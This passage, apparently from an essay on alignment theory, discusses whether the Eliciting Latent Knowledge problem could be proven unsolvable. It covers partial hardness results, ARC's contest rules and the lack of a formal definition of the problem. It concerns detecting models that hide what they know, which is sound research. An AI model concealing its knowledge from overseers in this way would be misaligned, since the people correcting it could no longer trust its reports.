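Alignment has partial results of this kind. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues covers training in which feedback depends only on behaviour, and the scrambling argument covers judgements made from finished weights. Nobody has found a single difficulty that explains both and also covers methods that follow a network through training. ARC attempted to define one hard situation in its contest rules by listing features of the known hard cases, all of which every proposal had to cope with at once. But these were separate obstacles, and ARC invited entrants to show that some of them couldn't occur together.

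A theorem of this sort would also need a precisely defined problem. Baker, Gill and Solovay could show that certain proofs would never settle P versus NP because everybody agreed on what settling it meant. Researchers don't agree on when a model knows something, or on which failure stories are plausible enough to count. Christiano calls the problem's vagueness a major reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical questions, although he suspects that full precision isn't essential. A convincing informal account might persuade researchers to change course, but a proof would need a formal definition, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect to have one for ELK until somebody has solved it. If they are right, nobody will be able to prove beforehand that ELK is unsolvable.
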